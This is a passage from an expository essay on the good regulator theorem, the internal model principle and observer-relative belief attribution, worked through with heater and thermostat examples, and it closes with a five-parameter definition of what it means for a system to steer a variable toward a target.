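A heater that gives 2 kW on mild days and 3 kW on cold days always keeps the room at 20 °C, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If its output on mild days were randomly 2 or 3 kW with equal probability, the room would be at 30 °C a quarter of the time, and the entropy would be about 0.81 bits.

The proof generalizes this. If a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the outcomes differ, then shifting some probability between the two actions can always make the outcomes less varied. So the best regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can use just one of them without changing the outcome. Conant and Ashby proved that the *simplest* of the best regulators therefore follow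 a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, and this rule is what they mean by a model.

Conant and Ashby's title therefore overstates the result in two ways. First, a regulator that chose at random between equally good actions would do just as well without following such a rule. They acknowledge this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Second, a rule like "2 kW at 0 °C, 3 kW at −10 °C" is much less than most people mean by a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that if making a model means working out a system's variables or structure from information about it, the original claim is false. The regulator only has to act *as if* it had first worked out the state of the system.

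The theorem also doesn't help identify a target. A heater that gave 1 kW on mild days and 2 kW on cold days would always produce 10 °C. The entropy of that outcome is also zero, so by this measure the heater is as good as the one that produces 20 °C.

The theorem also doesn't require feedback. Conant and Ashby's typical regulator is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, who can't correct the shot after firing. They call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their example of better control is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Sensors in its skin detect the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled at all. The brain centre that responds to cooler blood acts only as a reserve.

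### The internal model principle

The internal model principle is more precise and does concern feedback. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes its classical version, which covers linear systems. In this version, a controller can cancel disturbances completely, and still do so when the system it controls changes a little, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

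The heated room shows why. Suppose the outdoor temperature swings smoothly between −5 and 5 °C every day, slowly enough that our formula for the room still holds. To keep the room at exactly 20 °C, the power must swing between 1.5 and 2.5 kW. But the error is then always zero, so the controller can't use it to decide when to change the power. The controller must therefore generate the daily rhythm itself. In a steady frost it only has to produce a constant output, which the running total in integral control does.

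Baltieri and colleagues set out the assumptions behind a more abstract version of the principle:

1. The system consists of a controller, the thing it controls, and an environment that affects them but that they can't affect.
2. The system eventually reaches its target states from any starting point, and then stays there.
3. While it is in those states, the controller runs without using any information from the thing it controls.
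4. Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

They consider the third assumption strong and the fourth hard to justify. An ordinary thermostat violates the third, because it keeps responding to the room even while the temperature is within the range we want. Without the fourth, we can conclude that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the environment in particular. "Model" here means a correspondence that an outside designer can draw between the states of two systems, so the controller doesn't need a part that represents anything.

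### Beliefs for a thermostat

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that needs far fewer assumptions but gives the observer a larger role. The observer first chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent and environment that count as success. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

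Suppose a room warms by one degree at each step if its thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature and switches on at 19 °C or below, switches off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise stays as it was. Let the good set be every combination of thermostat state and room temperature in which the temperature is from 19 to 25 °C, a range that Virgo and colleagues use as an example. If the thermostat starts on at 19 °C, the system cycles through four combinations forever: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20.

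An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When it is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew the room was at 19 or 20 °C and then heated it by a degree would expect 20 or 21 °C. If the thermometer then read 21 °C, they would know the temperature exactly. The thermostat switches off at this point, and its new "belief" is 20 or 21 °C, which is less precise but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way.

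Their theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the beliefs we attribute to it never change. The same is true of the preset heater, which is a good regulator as long as the outdoor temperature stays at 0 °C. At the other extreme, the beliefs we attribute to a detective change as the detective follows clues and rules out suspects.

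So we can't use this theorem to separate steering from adapted behaviour either, but it does show fairly exactly what the observer contributes. According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer chooses which system to treat as the agent, where its boundary lies, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. They also hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. The preset heater doesn't keep the room between 19 and 25 °C in a climate that switches between 0 and −10 °C, so an observer can't choose to interpret it as doing so.

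Ruffini's own proposal adds a comparison that these theorems lack. He compares the shortest computer program that could produce a record of the output when the regulator is on with the shortest one when it is off. The regulator is good if switching it on makes the record simpler. The simpler the record becomes, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world share more than a little information. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, so in practice one would estimate it with a compression program. The preset heater fails this test in changeable weather, because it only adds 20 degrees to the record, which stays as irregular as before. The feedforward heater can pass, because the test doesn't require a feedback loop.

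### A definition with its choices written out

None of these results removes the need to choose, so a precise definition should state the choices. It has five parameters:

- a boundary, B, around the system
- a sensed variable, V, to which a sensor inside B responds
- a target set, G, of values of V
- a range of disturbances, D
- a time span, T

**The system inside B steers V toward G, relative to D and T, if:**

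1. after any disturbance in D, V is in G by the end of T; and
2. for at least some disturbances in D, V would be outside G at the end of T if we froze the sensor's signal at the value it had before the disturbance.

The second condition excludes the marble in its bowl, the preset heater and the feedforward heater, because none of them has a sensor that responds to the result. The preset heater may still pass if B includes its installer and T is a week. A viper that can't correct its strike fails if T is 60 milliseconds, but it can pass if T is long enough for a second bite.

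We can't choose the system's boundary by experiment, because no measurement could settle whether to ask about the thermostat or the household. But once we have drawn a boundary, we can isolate what is inside and test whether it still corrects its errors.

Experiments can do much more to identify V. If we stretch the curtain rod by hand, the heater doesn't respond, so it isn't controlling the rod's length. A change in the price of electricity shows that the household controls its spending rather than its consumption.

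The last three parameters depend on one another, so we can measure any one of them after choosing the other two. With the window open, our 5.5 kW heater keeps the room at 20 °C as long as it is no colder than −7.5 °C outside. If we widen the target set to 17–21 °C, the heater also hits the target at −10 °C outside, when the room settles at 17.5 °C. More time wouldn't bring the room to 20 °C in that weather, but it would help if the room were only slow to warm up.

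Some variables may still be impossible to tell apart within the chosen range. If D includes only weather and windows, the thermometer reading and the room temperature always agree, and no experiment within that range can show which of them the thermostat controls. To find out, we have to add the lamp to D.
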